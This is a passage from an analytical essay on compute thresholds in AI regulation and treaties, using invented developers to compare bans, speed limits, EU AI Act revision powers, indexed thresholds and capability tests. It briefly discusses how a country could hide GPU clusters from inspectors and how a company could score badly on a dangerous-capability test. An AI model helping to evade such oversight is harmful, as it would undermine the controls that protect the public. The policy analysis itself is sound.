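At Larkfield's prices, a developer could reach the lowest of these bans for about $1.1 million and the highest for $1.1 billion. The 10²⁴ ban would therefore affect small companies and well-funded research groups, while the 10²⁷ ban would affect only the richest laboratories. All the invented developers would exceed a limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Larkfield's model used 120 times the permitted compute, and even Tamarind's small distilled model used 1.8 × 10²⁴ without counting its synthetic data. Corvane's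 extra training on medical records would be 500 times the limit for later training. Under the two drafts with a 10²⁷ ban, Northgate and Larkfield would need licences, but Tamarind would not.

Limits on speed can matter more than limits on total operations. A limit of 10¹⁹ operations per second is about the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. Hardware at that limit would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations and could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ in a ninety-day run. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher and would allow 10²⁷ operations in 116 days. Larkfield's 31,200 H100s would be illegal under Miotti and colleagues' speed limit, although its training run would use far fewer total operations than the number at which their ban starts.

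The hardware threshold for monitoring is low, since two standard servers hold 16 H100s. It makes more sense as protection against someone improving an existing model than against someone training a large one from scratch. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would pass the 10²² monitoring threshold in about two weeks and reach the 10²³ limit on later training in about five months, but they would take about four years to reach the 10²⁴ ban.

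#### A low limit is harder to verify

Outsiders could not find clusters of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment, and that 1,000 need only air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. Even a site with 10,000 H100s, which satellites can usually spot, might escape notice if its owner worked hard to hide it.

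Suppose a country hides 10,000 H100s and runs them at half their peak speed. It would break the 10²⁴ ban in less than two and a half days and the 10²⁵ ban in just over three weeks. Breaking the 10²⁷ ban would take more than six years, by which time an informant or an inspector might well have found the site. A low limit would prevent more of the dangerous training if everyone complied, but inspectors would have very little time to catch anyone who did not.

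A treaty would also have to define which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²³ operations to train a model and 3 × 10²³ to generate data for it. If one country counts the data generation and another does not, the model is illegal only in the first. Most of the disputed items in the European guidelines would come up again, with a ban at stake instead of a duty to assess risks.

### Thresholds that should rise and limits that should fall

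Belfield describes 10²⁶ as a threshold that should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that treaty limits must fall, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a dangerous capability. Both can be right, because a regulator who wants to watch the leading developers has to raise the threshold as their training runs grow, while one who wants to prevent a particular capability has to lower it as that capability takes less computation to achieve.

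The table uses three assumptions: the largest training run in 2024 took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of the largest run grows fivefold a year (close to Epoch AI's estimate of past growth), and the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year.

| Year | Largest training run | 10²⁵ as a share of it | Threshold kept at a fifth of the largest run | Threshold that follows a fixed level of ability |
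|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 20% | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 4% | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.8% | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 2027 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

The two thresholds are equal in 2024 but differ by a factor of more than 3,000 three years later. A threshold left at 10²⁵ therefore covers more and more models far from the frontier and misses smaller ones that can do what a 10²⁵ model could do in 2024. Heim and Koessler accept that such efficiency gains may weaken the link between any given threshold and a level of risk.

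Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations would help only briefly, because the largest training run grows tenfold in about 17 months if growth is fivefold a year. A treaty that permanently banned training above 10²⁷ operations would instead become too loose as methods improved. At the assumed rate of improvement, a developer could achieve the same abilities with 10²⁴ operations after a little over six years, a thousandfold reduction that matches the gap between the treaty drafts.

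These rates could change. If chips or electricity became scarce, the largest runs would grow more slowly, and researchers might work harder on efficiency. That would be a reason to lower a limit on ability faster and raise a frontier threshold more slowly.

### Who can change the number

How quickly a number can change depends on whether its drafters put it in the treaty itself, an annex, a technical body's decisions or non-binding guidance.

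| Place | Who must consent to a change | Likely speed | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | Every party it will bind, usually with ratification at home | Years | High |
| Annex with a simplified procedure | A large majority of parties, or all of them if silence counts as consent | Months to a few years | High once the change takes effect |
| Technical body | The body's members | Days to months | Binding, but the number may change during a project |
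| Guidance | The authority that issues it | Weeks to months | Low, because a court can disagree |

Some treaties already let parties change a number without ratifying a new text. Under the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, if that majority includes most of the developed countries voting and most of the developing countries voting. The change normally binds every party after six months. An AI treaty could work the same way, although the United States or China might refuse to join if other countries could outvote it on limits for its own companies.

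Quick revisions also make it harder for companies to plan. Larkfield would plan a training run months in advance, and a threshold that officials can change in a few weeks may be different by the time the run ends. Officials can also abandon a number quickly, as the American government did with the country caps in its AI Diffusion Rule.

#### The Commission's unused power

The EU uses two of these approaches. The 10²³ figure is in guidance, which the European Commission can amend or withdraw by itself. The 10²⁵ figure is in the AI Act, but the Act lets the Commission change it through a delegated act, a binding measure that does not need a new law. The Commission can use the same power to add benchmarks and other indicators, to keep the test for systemic risk current as training methods improve and hardware becomes more efficient.

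A delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* called for the change to 10²⁶ to be in place before providers' duties began on 2 August 2025. But the consultation closed only 72 days before that date, so Parliament and the Council would both have had to approve the change early.

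The Commission does not appear to have used this power to change the threshold by early December 2026. The EU amended the Act that July, but Mondaq reports that the amendments did not suspend or defer the existing duties for general-purpose models, and its summary mentions no change to the threshold. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular reviews in which regulators and expert groups would assess the threshold as technology changes. A fixed date for each review would at least require the Commission to explain why it had kept the old threshold.

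There is a reasonable case for waiting to raise the threshold, because raising it would remove every model between the old and new numbers from coverage at once, while exemptions remove only harmless ones. Relying on exemptions works as long as few providers ask for them. With dozens of models above the threshold, officials could spend much of their time on exemptions for models that nobody considers advanced.

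#### Reviews without the power to revise

After its yearly review, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to replace the 10²⁶ threshold. If California alone raised the threshold to 10²⁷, a company with a model at 5 × 10²⁶ would stop being a frontier developer there but remain one in New York and Illinois. Legislators who want one definition across the country may therefore prefer to keep an outdated threshold.

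Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would give specialists more power by letting a technical body revise the limits as AI methods change. Suppose this body learns of a better training method and lowers the threshold for banned training runs from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ operations, with immediate effect. A company that had already used 6 × 10²³ operations on a lawful run would then be in breach. Exempting runs already under way would protect the company, but developers would then hurry to start large runs before each review.

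Drafters could let the specialist body lower a limit at once but require the parties' consent to raise it again. That suits a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, because training that goes ahead by mistake may be impossible to undo. It would also give the body great influence over an industry, so governments would probably want a way to overrule it, such as a vote within thirty days. Without one, a government that disagreed with a decision might leave the treaty.

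### Indexed thresholds, rankings and capability tests

A fixed number lets Larkfield check whether the rule would cover it before it buys any chips. The number will become outdated, but legislators can deal with this by adding an expiry date. If 10²⁶ lapsed after three years unless they renewed it, it could not stay in force through neglect. They would also need to name a default number to replace it, or a deadlocked legislature could end the whole rule by doing nothing.

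A rule could index its threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run. Northgate's run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ and Larkfield would be covered. If Northgate then trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ and Larkfield would lose its duties, even though its model was no safer than before. Larkfield also could not predict the threshold, because Northgate keeps its plans secret.

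A schedule published in advance would solve the problem of secrecy, but the threshold could rise faster than the size of training runs. If the law raised the threshold fivefold every year while the largest runs grew only threefold, one that started at a fifth of the largest run would reach 93 per cent of it after three years, and soon no model would be covered. A regulator could avoid this by announcing a new threshold each January based on the previous year's confidential reports, which would give developers a year of certainty at a time.

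The AI Act already sets a moving standard in words by defining high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The European Commission does not treat this as a fixed level, so a provider can argue that its model no longer belongs in the top group because others have overtaken it. A moving standard makes sense for directing officials' attention to the newest risks, but a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2025 can still do so after better models appear.

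A rule could instead cover the five companies with the largest training runs. Belfield expects frontier governance to concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies, so a short list might include most of the developers that matter. It would also keep the regulator's workload steady. But suppose the fifth company trained its model with 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations and Larkfield, in sixth place, used 1.2 × 10²⁶. Larkfield would not be covered, although the 8 per cent difference is smaller than the usual error in estimating compute. If two of the top five then merged, Larkfield would become subject to the rule without having done anything.

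A ranking is easier to defend for duties that are expensive to enforce, such as having inspectors permanently on site, because a regulator with money for only five teams has to choose which developers to inspect. Other developers above a fixed threshold could still have to report incidents and publish their risk assessments.

**Capability tests** would remove the need for a compute threshold, but the AI Office considered existing benchmarks too immature to classify models reliably. FIZ Karlsruhe replied that developers trust benchmarks enough to advertise with them, and that a company that deliberately scored badly would make its product look weak. This is a good argument about tests of general ability, but it doesn't apply to a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, because a company would lose few customers by scoring badly on that.

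The details of a capability test are as open to dispute as those of a compute count. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* lists six areas of ability, including autonomy and advanced software engineering. It argues that a modified model should pass a comparison with the original if it scores no higher in a majority of relevant areas. A model could therefore become much better at working autonomously and writing software, stay the same in the other four areas, and still pass. If capability tests were an optional alternative to a compute threshold, each company would choose whichever let it avoid the duties.

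FIZ Karlsruhe suggested a compromise for general-purpose models in case the Commission insisted on using compute. Models below a low threshold would never be covered, models above a high one always would be, and officials would consider other evidence about those in between. If the same approach were used for systemic risk, with hypothetical thresholds of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, it would cover Larkfield automatically and require officials to look more closely at Tamarind's distilled model, which the current European threshold misses. Officials would have to examine many more models than they do now and keep lowering the 10²⁴ threshold as small models improved, though the tests in the middle band would give them some evidence about how far to lower it.
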